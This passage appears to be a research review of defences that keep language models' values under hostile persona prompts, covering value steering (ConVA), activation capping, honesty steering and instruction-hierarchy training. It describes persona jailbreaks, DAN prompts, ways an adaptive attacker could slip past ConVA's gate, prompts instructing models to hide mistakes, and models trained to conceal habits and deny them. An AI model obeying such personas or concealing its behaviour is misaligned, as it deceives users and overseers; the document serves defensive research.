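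The target, P0, matters too. For Llama-2, Jin and colleagues set it from 0.88 for conformity to 0.975 for security. They describe P0 as 1 − 0.1ˣ for a whole number x, which allows 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, but only the target for hedonism, 0.9, fits that rule. The other nine look hand-tuned. The researchers don't mention separate questions for tuning them, so ConVA's success rates may be somewhat inflated.

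### The gate

The classifier scores even questions unrelated to the target value, such as a question about the orbit of Mars when the value is security. A low score would then trigger a large, unnecessary push. ConVA therefore has a gate, a second classifier that estimates from the input text whether the question concerns the target value. If the estimate is below a threshold, ε is 0. For the gate, Jin and colleagues use a detector that another team built to identify human values in arguments, with a separate threshold for each value, from 0.007 for hedonism to 0.6 for achievement.

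To see what the gate protects, they tested Llama-2 on four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam: jurisprudence, global facts, astronomy and business ethics.

| Version of Llama-2 | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.476 |
| ConVA with the gate | 0.455 |
| ConVA without the gate | 0.272 |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 0.25. The model lost about 90% of its advantage over guessing without the gate and about 9% with it. The test covers only four of MMLU's 57 subjects, and one of them, business ethics, is an odd choice for a subject unrelated to any value, but a difference this large is unlikely to disappear on other subjects.

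The gate is therefore an essential part of the method. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026) uses ConVA as a baseline without the gate, so the intervention acts on every prompt. This is a fair way to compare how strongly methods control values, but any side effects measured this way come from a version of ConVA that Jin and colleagues had already found to do badly on unrelated questions.

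### Ratings by three people

The researchers first tested ConVA without any hostile prompt. They had Llama-2 answer ten dilemmas for each value using three methods: ConVA, the one-line positive prompt, and fixed-strength steering with a difference-in-means vector. Three labellers judged whether each answer fitted the target value.

| | One-line positive prompt | Fixed-strength steering | ConVA |
|---|---|---|---|
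| Labeller 1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Labeller 2 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Labeller 3 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.83 |

The labellers agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa of 0.90), and ConVA's lead is much too large to be sampling error. The labellers also rated at least 99% of ConVA's answers as fluent, compared with about 86% for fixed-strength steering, which sometimes misspelled words.

GPT-4o's verdicts on all 100 questions per value showed the same pattern. ConVA beat the other methods by an average of 29.6% on Llama-2, and it also did better on most values in eight other models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. These are relative gains, so a 30% gain could mean a rise from 0.50 to 0.65. The average gains on the other models ranged from 13.8% to 98.5%, though the paper lists only five figures for six of those models.

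The one-line prompt is a weak baseline because it doesn't tell the model to choose a side. Asked whether to celebrate traditional holidays at the expense of modern ones, Llama-2 with the prompt praised tradition and then advised a balance. With ConVA, it praised tradition and never mentioned the other side. The ConVA answer scores higher, but it isn't clearly better advice.

Llama-2 is also old, and the newer models that Zhang and colleagues tested always put stated values first. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) cites earlier work in which prompting beat steering on a broad benchmark of concepts and vectors made from an instruction steered models less than the instruction itself did. ConVA's large lead over prompting may therefore not hold for a current model with a carefully written prompt.

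A vector that simply made the model say yes could also do well on Jin and colleagues' questions. All ten example questions they print for achievement propose the achievement option, as in whether Jacob should focus on becoming the top salesperson instead of mentoring new employees. Such a vector would score 100% on these ten. The printed questions for hedonism, security and tradition also put the target option first.

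Simple agreement with the proposed option can't fully explain ConVA's success, because ConVA would then work equally well for every value, and it doesn't. But it could explain part of it, especially if the vectors share a general contrast between upholding and resisting. Two easy tests would be to reverse the order of the options, and to steer with the vector of an unrelated value and see whether the model still picks the proposed option.

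### The weak result for power

ConVA and the baselines all controlled power less well than the other values, so Jin and colleagues infer that the limit comes from the model, for example its size or training data. Some of their other results fit this. The vector for power produced few recognizable words, and when they used only 80% of the sentence pairs on a 14-billion-parameter model, control fell by 13% to 40% for power and achievement but not for hedonism or stimulation.

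Post-training may also be responsible. If it discourages seeking status or control over others, it would make power harder for ConVA to promote and benevolence easier to protect.

This matters little for a defence, because few operators need to protect power as a value in their chatbot. But it shows that a control success rate averaged over ten values can hide a low rate for one of them.

### The test against a negative prompt

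Jin and colleagues tested whether ConVA can counteract a negative prompt that tells Llama-2-7b-chat to play someone who violates the target value. They asked the model the usual dilemmas and plotted the control success rate for each value in four conditions: the one-line positive prompt alone, ConVA alone, ConVA with the negative prompt, and ConVA with the positive prompt.

They report that ConVA controlled values no worse with the negative prompt than without it. It worked slightly better with the positive prompt than with the negative one, so they suggest that prompting and steering could complement each other. They conclude that ConVA can reverse negative guidance, and their abstract claims that it ensures target values "even with opposite and potentially malicious input prompts".

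The figure shows that ConVA works about as well with the negative prompt as without it. It has no bar for the negative prompt without ConVA, so it doesn't show how far the prompt alone moved the model.

| | No guidance | Negative prompt alone | ConVA alone | ConVA with negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the prompt is strong | 40% | 5% | 80% | 80% |
| If the prompt is weak | 40% | 38% | 80% | 80% |

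The published bars would look the same whether the persona prompt was strong or weak. If it was weak, ConVA mostly overcame the model's usual indecision rather than reversing a serious attack.

It is hard to tell which case is closer to the truth. Opposing roles reliably lowered the target value in the ten newer models that Zhang and colleagues studied, but when Ghandeharioun and colleagues instructed the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 to comply with harmful requests, it had almost no effect. Jin and colleagues print the wording of their positive prompt but not their negative one, so readers can't judge how strong the negative prompt was.

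Adding the missing bar would only partly help, because the control success rate counts both non-committal answers and answers that reject the value as "No". The prompt could therefore turn many non-committal answers into rejections while barely changing the rate. Counting the two kinds of answer separately would reveal this. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* does something similar by scoring every answer on two rival ethical frameworks.

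The test also used only one 7-billion-parameter model, although the researchers had eight others available for the tests without hostile prompts. Each question was a single dilemma built around one value, so the persona could not develop over a conversation. *Model vs. User* covers several turns, but it has only two value trade-offs, with five scenarios each, and one simulated user.

### An attacker who adapts

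The experiment used a negative prompt fixed in advance and did not test ConVA against someone trying to defeat it. An attacker could try many prompts and keep the ones that worked, as the automated search by Shen and colleagues did.

The gate is the most obvious weak point, because the attacker writes the input it evaluates. In the experiment, the prompt told the model to violate a specific value, so the input probably contained many words related to that value, which would make the gate likely to open. But a persona can lead a model to violate a value without mentioning it, and a long character description can make the input seem mostly about something else. If the gate's estimate falls below the threshold, ε is 0 at every layer and the negative prompt has its full effect.

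Removing the gate closes this gap, but then the model does little better than guessing on the exam questions. With a lower threshold, the gate would miss fewer attacks but interfere with more unrelated questions. The gate could also be applied to the question alone, which would be feasible when the persona is in the system prompt but harder when a user puts both in one message. Jin and colleagues tested none of these variants against an attacker.

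The classifier has a similar weakness. ConVA checks whether the model's activations look like those of text that expresses the value, not what the model recommends. If a persona constantly talks about keeping the family safe but always recommends the riskiest investment, its activations could score above the target for security, and ConVA would leave them unchanged. Whether such personas exist for real models is an open question, but an attacker with a copy of the model and its classifier could search for them automatically.

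A user can tell a model to ignore its system prompt, and the model may obey, but text can't directly switch off ConVA's steering, because it runs outside the text, on the company's own computers. An attacker has to influence the activations or the gate through the prompt, without seeing the result. Only operators who can run the model themselves, or whose provider offers steering, can use this defense.

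### Steering against instructions about style and code

Other researchers have tested whether steering still works despite contrary instructions, though on simpler properties than values. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) presents a defence meant to stop competitors from training small models on a large model's answers. It steers the large model into an odd writing style, such as dense jargon, for users suspected of doing this. The paper tests whether such a user can remove the style with an instruction that forbids jargon and demands plain English.

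The large model was Google's gemma-3-12b-it, and the questions were school-level maths problems. The model followed the user's instruction to explain simply when the jargon came from a system prompt, but kept writing jargon when it came from steering.

The evidence for this is one printed answer under each condition. The paper reports no success rate, and the two answers are to different problems. The plain one works out a babysitter's pay, while the steered one seems to be about saving for a wallet, though the jargon makes it hard to tell. The steered answer opens with a garbled sentence, proposes differential calculus for simple arithmetic, and is cut off by the authors before it reaches a result. This example shows that an instruction failed to remove the style once, but not that the model could still solve the problem.

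Unlike ConVA, Ngo and Chattopadhyay's steering sets the push to a fixed fraction of the length of the activations, whatever the user writes. For jargon, the fraction was 3% at one layer and 8% at another. Resisting an instruction therefore doesn't seem to require a push that adjusts to the prompt. Style may also be easier to steer than a value, because style affects almost every word, while a value may show only in which option the model recommends.

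Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) ran a broader test in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*. They steered three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters towards one option in each of five pairs of programming languages or libraries, such as Python and C++. In the hardest condition, the prompt explicitly asked for the other option. This is close to the experiment needed for ConVA, and whether code is in Python is easier to judge than whether a response follows a value.

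Each steering direction was computed as a difference in means and applied at a single layer, which was chosen on half of the prompts before testing on the other half. Steering often overrode the explicit request. It worked best for common choices such as Python and NumPy, and was weaker and less consistent for rarer ones such as Boost (a C++ library) and CuPy (a library for graphics cards). Results also varied between models, with the most moderate override in Llama3.1-8B. In a separate test without a conflicting request, very strong steering made the code repetitive or incomplete.

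The models made the common choices by default when the prompt mentioned neither side. If values behave the same way, steering would restore a value that a model already favours more easily than it would instil one that the model rarely expresses. That would help a defence, since an operator usually wants to restore the model's ordinary values, not add new ones. This pattern would also fit ConVA's weak result for power.

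## Can steering hold a model to its usual behaviour under a hostile persona prompt?

Steering can undo much of a hostile persona's effect on a model's behaviour, but in most published tests some of the harm remained. ConVA protects one value at a time, so an operator has to know which value an attacker will target. A persona such as a con man or a sadist violates several at once. Two teams have therefore steered towards broader targets than a single Schwartz value. Lu and colleagues push a model back towards its usual assistant character. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) pushes it back towards honest or compassionate conduct.

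### A constant push towards the Assistant

The Assistant Axis is the direction in a model's activations from the average role-played character to the default Assistant. The simplest defence adds a fixed amount of this direction to the activations at one middle layer, at every token of every conversation. Lu and colleagues tested it on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, using the 1,100 persona jailbreaks that had mostly succeeded against the undefended models.

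Steering lowered the rate of harmful answers considerably, while refusals rose only slightly and only in some models. Usually the model still answered but replaced the harmful advice with something harmless. For example, Llama playing an eco-extremist had recommended vandalism and cyberattacks against polluting businesses. With steering, it recommended boycotts and reports to regulators.

Such an answer is often better than a refusal, because someone with a legitimate reason for asking still gets help. But the published examples vary in quality. Qwen, playing the head of a trafficking ring who explains how he picks victims, gave generic advice on recruiting employees, which is harmless but doesn't answer the question. Other answers kept part of the persona's outlook. Llama, playing an author who wants women subordinated, still proposed training programmes for women's "perceived skill gaps".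 Gemma, playing an activist who promotes self-harm as protest, told the user that drastic measures are sometimes necessary, then recommended seeking help.

The harmful response rate may miss answers like these. The judge is instructed to consider mainly whether a person could use the answer for the harmful purpose, and to pick a milder label when in doubt. An answer that drops the practical advice but keeps the contempt could therefore count as harmless. This matters a lot when the prompt attacks the model's values, though little when it asks for ransomware.

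### Activation capping

A constant push also changes conversations that need no correction. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when the activations move too far from the Assistant. At each token it applies the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v, and τ is the threshold. "min" means the smaller of the two numbers in the brackets.

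Suppose that τ is 2 and a token's projection is −3. Then ⟨h, v⟩ − τ is −5, which is smaller than 0, so the rule subtracts −5v. This is the same as adding 5v, and it raises the projection to 2. If the projection is 4, the difference is 2, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. Despite its name, the rule sets a floor of τ on the projection and no upper limit. ConVA's strength formula sets the same kind of floor along a value vector.

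Capping changes only the component along the axis. Suppose there are three dimensions, the axis is the first, and capping moves a hostile character from (−3, −4, 2) to (2, −4, 2). If the −4 is what makes this character a demon rather than an angel, capping leaves it unchanged. Capping therefore relies on the tendency of models near the Assistant to behave well, and doesn't remove the wickedness itself.

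### Choosing the threshold and the layers

To set τ, the team recorded the projections of 912,000 answers that each model had given as the default Assistant or in character. They tried thresholds at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th best balanced reducing harm with preserving ability. That threshold is also close to the average projection of the model's ordinary Assistant answers, so capping in effect holds the model at the Assistant's typical position.

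The percentile is confusing because the Assistant lies at one end of the axis, so most in-character answers should fall below its average. The numbers make sense if percentiles are counted from the Assistant end. *Social Priors* (2026), which reuses the team's released settings for Qwen, supports this reading because it lists the thresholds along a "role direction" that presumably points away from the Assistant. In that case the floor would move about three quarters of the recorded answers. It would also move many ordinary answers slightly, since a good share of them must fall below their own average and each moves only as far as the floor.

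Capping helped only when the researchers applied it to several neighbouring layers at once, with a separate axis for each. They tried ranges of 4, 8 and 16 layers in Qwen and 8, 16 and 24 in Llama, at different depths. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. Capping one layer may not be enough because, as with ConVA, later layers can undo the change. The capping results don't cover Gemma.

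### Nearly 60% fewer harmful answers

With the best settings, capping cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%. To check for side effects, the team gave the capped models 541 instruction-following tasks (IFEval), 1,400 knowledge questions (MMLU Pro), 1,000 school maths problems (GSM8k) and 171 questions on emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench). They included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken soft skills. Overall performance did not fall, and some settings slightly raised a few scores.

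The undefended models gave harmful answers between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, so a 60% cut still leaves a rate of roughly 26% to 35%. That is more than five times the rate for the same questions without a persona.

The 60% may also somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the team chose the threshold and layers based on results from this type of jailbreak and the same four capability tests. They don't describe a separate set of jailbreaks for the final measurement.

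Persona attacks also seem harder to reverse than other jailbreaks. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports a defence that strengthens refusal in non-transformer models. With the defence in place, 5.0% of attacks that forced the opening words of the answer still succeeded, compared with 16.5% of those that presented the request as fiction and 30.0% of those that assigned a persona.

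### Replaying conversations with the cap on

The jailbreak test measures single answers. To test capping over whole conversations, Lu and colleagues resent the model the user messages from four conversations that had gone wrong, this time applying the cap at every token.

In the insider-trading conversation, the capped Qwen still played the information broker, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. In the conversation about AI consciousness, it hedged instead of telling the user that they were on to something real. When a third user, who was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience, kept withdrawing from other people, the uncapped Qwen promised to be with them forever, while the capped version was supportive but suggested talking to others. The uncapped Llama endorsed another user's wish to leave the world behind, but the capped version treated such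 statements as signs of serious distress.

Three of these four conversations contained no hostile persona prompt, so a filter for malicious instructions would have had nothing to catch in them. Capping acts on the activations, whatever caused them to shift.

The replays are also weak evidence for other reasons. The user's later messages were written in reply to the uncapped answers, and a real user might have calmed down or pushed harder after a different answer. The researchers found that this did not seriously disrupt the conversations. They also used the four cases to confirm their choice of settings, so the cases are not an independent test. They do not claim that the capped answers are the best way to respond to someone at risk.

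Movement along the axis may sometimes be a side effect of the problem rather than its cause. *Social Priors* examines four fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B, each with its own learned assumptions about the social world. All four had moved away from the Assistant along the axis, but capping did not affect their endorsement of those assumptions, which stayed at 0.97 or higher. Training caused these changes, not a prompt, but capping could fail in the same way against a persona prompt that changes a model's beliefs. Nobody seems to have tested this.

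### Prompts that ask for dishonesty or coldness

Herbster and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether steering can restore a specific kind of good behaviour that a malicious system prompt forbids. They used Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, a newer Qwen model than the one Lu's team capped.

In the dishonesty test, the system prompt gives the model a job and describes a mistake it made earlier, such as missing a security hole in a code review. The affected user then asks about the work. The honest and dishonest versions of the prompt differ only in the final instruction, which is either to report the mistake or to deflect. The judge has the information the model should disclose, so omitting it counts as dishonesty. In the dismissiveness test, users bring emotional problems and the system prompt makes the model respond coldly.

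To find the honesty direction, the researchers had the model answer 50 training scenarios under both versions of the prompt. They averaged the activations at one layer over each answer and, as in ConVA, took the direction from a linear classifier trained to tell honest answers from dishonest ones. The classifier also gives a boundary m, the projection at which it assigns equal probability to both kinds of answer. It classifies tokens with a projection below m as dishonest and those above m as honest.

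The team compared three ways to use this direction. Uniform steering shifts every token by the same amount, a multiple of the distance between the average honest answer and the average dishonest one.

Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) checks each token first. If the token's projection ρ (the Greek letter rho) is at or above m, StTP leaves it alone. Otherwise it moves the token to a fixed target,

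s = μ + α · σ

where μ is the average projection of the honest training answers, σ is their standard deviation, and α sets how far beyond the average the target lies.

Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) makes the same check but pushes by an amount that depends on how far the token is from the boundary:

push = 2α · (m − ρ)

With α = 1, the token ends up as far above the boundary as it was below it. Larger values of α move it higher.

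The table shows how each method changes three invented tokens. The boundary and the capping floor are both 2, the uniform push and the StTP target are both 5, and StMP uses α = 1.

| Projection before | Uniform steering | Capping | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Uniform steering pushes every token equally, including the one at 4, which is already above the threshold. The other three methods act only on tokens below the threshold. Capping raises them only to the threshold. StTP moves them all to 5, so a token at 1.9 jumps by 3.1 while one at 2.1 doesn't move. StMP avoids this jump because a token just below the threshold barely moves, and the token at −3 gets the largest push of all.

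The real settings were much stronger than those in the table. For honesty, the best StTP target was 36 standard deviations above the average honest answer. StMP worked best with α = 4, which makes the push eight times the shortfall. Both were the highest values tested, so a stronger push might have recovered more honesty or damaged the text.

### How much honesty and compassion came back

A model judge, GPT-oss-120B, scored honesty, compassion and non-toxicity from 0 to 100. The abusive prompt, which tells the model to insult the people a user mentions, was a later test of the methods on an attack they weren't developed against.

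| Hostile prompt | Model | Good prompt, no steering | Hostile prompt, no steering | Uniform | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | Llama | 93 | 24 | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| Dishonest | Qwen | 94 | 31 | 80 | 66 | 54 |
| Dismissive | Llama | 81 | 25 | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| Dismissive | Qwen | 83 | 20 | 71 | 77 | 78 |
| Abusive | Llama | 89 | 20 | 85 | 83 | 79 |
| Abusive | Qwen | 92 | 21 | 86 | 92 | 93 |

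The fourth column shows how far each hostile prompt moved the model when nothing opposed it, a comparison the ConVA experiment lacked. The prompts caused drops of 56 to 71 points, so steering reversed a real effect here.

Steering restored compassion and civility almost completely, but not honesty. On Qwen, StMP recovered only 23 of the 63 points lost under the dishonest prompt, bringing the average score to 54. On the judge's scale, a score between 45 and 59 means non-committal avoidance, and full disclosure starts at 90. The average may combine confessions and lies, but the steered model still isn't honest. The activations of honest and dishonest answers overlap more than those of compassionate and dismissive ones, which makes it harder for the boundary to identify the tokens that need steering.

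The scores in the table come from steering every token, including those of the hostile prompt. When the researchers steered only the tokens of the answer, StTP's honesty score on Llama fell from 77 to 42. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from changing how the model processes the hostile instructions before it writes anything.

The scores are probably a little high, because the team picked the layer and the strength from the same sweeps that produced them. The hostile test prompts also resembled those used to find the directions, and the abusive prompt needed new examples and its own direction. So an operator still has to guess which trait an attacker will target. Capping has an advantage here, because the Assistant Axis comes from hundreds of ordinary roles rather than examples of the attack.

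### Side effects on ability and repetition

Steering towards honesty can make a model worse at unrelated tasks. Without steering, Llama correctly answered 82.2% of questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With honesty steering, it scored 78.9% under StMP, about 69% under uniform steering and 65.8% under StTP.

Herbster and colleagues conclude that uniform steering harms ability the most, but on this exam StTP did worse than uniform steering. They explain that in Llama the activations on neutral text, such as exam questions, lie near or below the honesty boundary. StTP sends every token below the boundary to a distant target, whereas StMP hardly moves those just below it. On Qwen, both methods stayed within about 2.5 points of the unsteered model. StTP's weakness therefore depends on where the boundary falls in each model, which an operator would have to check.

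Their broader conclusion does hold for the abusive prompt. A judge compared the steered and unsteered Llama's answers to general requests, so a 50% win rate for the steered model means no loss. At the strength that best restored civility, uniform steering won 6% of the comparisons. Across all strengths tested, StTP won 44% to 51% and StMP won 49% to 53%.

Most steering studies test single answers, so the team also ran longer conversations. A steered copy of the model, given the hostile prompt, talked to an unsteered copy that played the user. In the honesty test, the user asked about different parts of a cover-up over five turns. The scenarios included Volkswagen's emissions cheating and the blood-testing company Theranos. In the compassion test, a distressed user talked to the model for ten turns.

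All three methods kept the model honest or compassionate throughout, but the model repeated itself most under uniform steering, less under StTP and least under StMP. The researchers counted sentences that closely matched one from an earlier turn, and four-word sequences that had already appeared. These counts rise in any long conversation, so the researchers compared them with counts from unsteered models. In the honesty test, the model repeated itself about as much under StMP as an unsteered model with an honest prompt did. In the compassion test, the share of repeated sequences within a single answer rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn under uniform steering, but hardly changed under StMP.

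This is probably because uniform steering continues after the model has recovered. It kept the activations far beyond those of ordinary honest or compassionate answers on every turn, while under StTP and StMP they settled much closer to the normal range.

### One honesty direction on other tasks

The researchers then applied the honesty direction they had found in Llama to tasks unrelated to their training scenarios. MASK is a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Among Us is a party game in which impostors hide among the crew and lie to avoid discovery. Language models played every part. For the last two rows, the team first fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which made it behave badly on unrelated questions as well, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

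| Measure, on Llama | No steering | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers on MASK | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Games of Among Us won by the crew, with only the impostors steered | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| Honest answers on MASK after the harmful fine-tuning | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Misaligned answers after the harmful fine-tuning | 40.7% | 24.2% | 20.8% |

The MASK result also held for Qwen, where honest answers rose from 63.2% to 78.4% with StTP and 76.0% with StMP. Uniform steering did as well (78.8%), so the reason to prefer the selective methods is their milder side effects.

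The Among Us result is harder to interpret. The team left out uniform steering to make sure the impostors lost because they were honest, not because they played badly. They say StTP causes no measurable capability loss, but the same honesty steering had lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points. Part of the jump to 95% could therefore come from impostors playing worse, so StMP's 80% is cleaner evidence that honesty made them lose.

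The direction in the last two rows came from Llama before the fine-tuning and still worked afterwards, so an operator defending a model could find the direction once in a trusted version and keep using it on later ones. But greater honesty did not restore good conduct in general. The fine-tuned model was now more honest on MASK than the original Llama, yet it still gave misaligned answers to more than a fifth of the questions, compared with none before the fine-tuning.

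The direction also helped to expose concealed behaviour. AuditBench consists of models trained to have a hidden habit and to deny it, and an AI investigator tries to identify the habit. The investigator succeeded in 42% to 44% of cases without steering, and in 83% to 91% when it could steer the model with StTP or StMP. With the benchmark's own honesty-steering tool it succeeded in only 35% to 39%, so results depend heavily on the quality of the direction and the method.

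### Does anchoring a model spoil legitimate role-play?

A defence that holds a model to its default character could also make it worse at playing the characters that users want. Neither team measured this. Lu's team ran four capability tests, including emotional intelligence and following instructions, but none of them tested staying in character. The closest evidence is a single conversation in which the capped Qwen was still willing to play the information broker.

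Capping probably does some damage to harmless role-play. Its floor is near the Assistant's own average and applies to every character, so it pushes a kindly ghost more than a consultant. Writers may notice too, because capping would also act on requests for particular creative voices. Such requests probably explain why Gemma moved away from the Assistant during some writing tasks in the long conversations used to measure drift.

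Danilov and colleagues found that features involved in storytelling work against the Assistant character in Gemma-3-4B. They suggest that the model leaves that character partly through the same machinery whether it is playing a role or telling a story. If larger models work this way, steering them towards the Assistant could weaken their fiction in general, even when nobody has assigned a persona.

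People who build role-play products would also rate a flattened character poorly. *DynSess (2026)*, a framework for evaluating role-playing models, has its judge give 1 point out of 5 to a character that has completely turned into a generic AI. It also penalizes a character that gives up its personality when a user provokes it. Capping is supposed to have close to this effect on a villain.

Role-play also has uses outside entertainment. Researchers often have one model play the user when they test another, and *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector (2026)* studies how the assistant character intrudes on these simulations. Lu and colleagues had to tell their own simulated users not to act like an assistant. A capped model would probably be worse at playing the user.

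Results from the game Among Us come closest to measuring how much steering harms role-play. An impostor has to lie to play properly, so a 95% win rate for the crew shows that honesty steering works as a defence, but also that it stops the model from playing a good opponent.

Steering along a single trait should usually do less damage than capping. StTP and StMP leave a token unchanged if it lies above the boundary, so a model playing an honest pirate should stay in character, while capping would push any pirate persona towards the Assistant. The advantage shrinks if neutral text already falls below the boundary, as it does for honesty in Llama.

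An operator could also switch the cap off in a game or a companion app, but users of those products assign personas all the time, so the defence would be missing where hostile personas are most likely. Alternatively, a lower floor would leave mild characters alone and act only on those furthest from the Assistant. Lu's team compared several thresholds, but judged them only by harmful answers and the four capability tests. They might have preferred a lower floor if they had also scored role-play.

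## Can training or added instructions make a model keep its values while playing a role?

Added instructions and training both make it harder to turn a model against its values, but neither makes the model reliable. Both help more against a hostile user than against a hostile system prompt. Training can also make a persona's answers less harmful, though the portrayal usually becomes less faithful as a result.

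### Safety reminders

An extra instruction is the easiest defence to apply, because it needs no access to the model's activations or weights. The best-known version, Self-Reminder, dates from 2023. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gives its wording. One sentence before the user's request tells the model to be a responsible AI and avoid harmful content, and another after the request repeats this. According to *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025), the original greatly reduced jailbreak success without hurting performance on standard tasks.

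In *Toward Stable Value Alignment*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a reminder as a baseline for their own defence. The reminder told four small models to be helpful, harmless and honest and to decline harmful requests. The models then faced 1,000 attacks, made by adding strings of characters found by an automated search to 200 harmful requests. The reminder cut the share of successful attacks by 41% to 50% on three of the models, but by only 3% on GPT-2, a 2019 model that was not trained to follow instructions. Reminders and persona prompts both work through a model's tendency to follow instructions.

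Unlike those attack strings, a hostile persona contradicts the reminder. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing that case in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*. They gave LRC-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, a system prompt describing an honest, kind and upright character. They then attacked it with three sets of plain harmful requests and two sets of harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak templates. One of these two used "DAN" prompts, which typically tell the model to play a character without rules.

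The system prompt lowered the average success rate over the five sets from 37.2% to 33.0%. Pang and colleagues don't report the sets separately for this defence, but a fall of 4.2 points in the average means the five rates fell by a total of 21 points. Without the defence, the two jailbreak sets had success rates of 77.2% and 70.3%. Even if all 21 points came from these two sets, their average would fall only from about 74% to 63%. So most jailbreaks still worked, unless the system prompt made the model worse on plain requests.

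Neither experiment tested ordinary questions about values. A model reminded to be responsible still has no instruction about what to advise Sarah, who must choose between a holiday and saving for her child. An operator who wants cautious advice would have to state that value, and the model would have two contradictory instructions about which values to favour. Jin and colleagues found that ConVA worked slightly better with a positive prompt than with a negative one, so stating the value may help even when another defence is in place.

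A reminder can also be tailored to the conversation. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) covers assistants that store facts about their users, some of which can make a harmful request look justified. Its method has the model find such facts and write a reminder for that request, so that understanding the user is kept separate from approving of what they want.

### Ranking instructions by source

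A model can resolve a contradiction between a reminder and a persona more consistently if it has a rule for which one takes priority. Developers therefore train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of text in the input. OpenAI ranks system messages from OpenAI itself first, then developer messages from the business that builds on the model, then user messages, and finally the output of tools such as web search. In this scheme, the system prompt that a bank writes for its chatbot is a developer message.

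*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) states the rule formally. The rule starts with all possible answers and goes through the sources of instructions in order of priority. At each step, it keeps only the answers that satisfy that source's instructions. If none would remain, it skips the conflicting instructions and moves to the next source. The table applies the rule to invented instructions for Sarah's question.

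| System message | Developer message | User message | Advice that the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about values | Recommend prudent choices | Answer as a hedonist who despises saving | Save the money |
| Nothing about values | Answer as a hedonist who despises saving | Asks the question | Take the holiday |
| Recommend prudent choices | Answer as a hedonist who despises saving | Asks the question | Save the money |

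The hierarchy protects prudence when the persona comes from the user, as in the first row. When it comes from the business, as in the second row, no higher-ranked instruction conflicts with it, so a model that follows the hierarchy perfectly will play the hedonist.

To train a model to follow high-priority rules over lower-priority messages, Guo and colleagues at OpenAI wrote tasks with a simple rule, such as including the word "kiwi" in the answer. An attacker model wrote lower-priority messages to make the trained model break the rule, testing and revising them as it went. A short program checked each answer, so the trained model couldn't earn a reward by fooling a judge. The researchers also penalised needless refusals in other tasks, because a model could otherwise obey many rules by refusing everything.

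They trained GPT-5-Mini this way and tested it on conflicts unlike the training tasks. Each score is the share of cases where the model obeyed the higher-ranked source.

| Conflict between | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| System and user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer and user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System and developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |

When people adapted their attacks to the model, the share it resisted rose from 63.8% to 88.2% after training, so roughly one attack in eight still worked. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model stayed as helpful as before. This is the best evidence that reminding a model of its values in the system prompt can work, provided that the model has learned to rank the reminder above the user's text. The training made the model slightly worse in ordinary chat, where its win rate against OpenAI's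 older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

How far this protects values is less clear. Guo and colleagues left out tasks that a program can't grade, such as jailbreaks. The safety result shows that the training carries over to some of them, but conflicts with a safety policy are more explicit than most value conflicts. For example, a system prompt that asks for sound financial advice doesn't plainly contradict a user who asks for a cheerful gambler's advice.

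Training on the instruction hierarchy is also common outside OpenAI. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to make models reason about conflicts before answering. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the user prompts to contradict the system prompt. Such training doesn't always hold. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that internally give the user's request more weight than the system's safety constraint.

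### When the harmful guidance is in the system prompt

The hierarchy offers little protection from the business that deploys the model and writes its instructions. The closest test of this is conflicts between system and developer messages, where Guo and colleagues' training made no difference. The model already obeyed the system message in 86% of these conflicts, so OpenAI's rules usually override the business's instructions, but only if a rule covers the case. People who run an open-weight model themselves write every message that ranks above the user's, so no higher-ranked message can override theirs.

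Training on the instruction hierarchy could make a hostile system prompt more effective. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) ranks instructions on five levels and puts an application's persona at the top, in the developer's system prompt. A model trained on this order should keep its persona, even a bigoted one, when the user objects. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that models learn to trust the system prompt even without special training, because the answers in their training conversations nearly always obey it.

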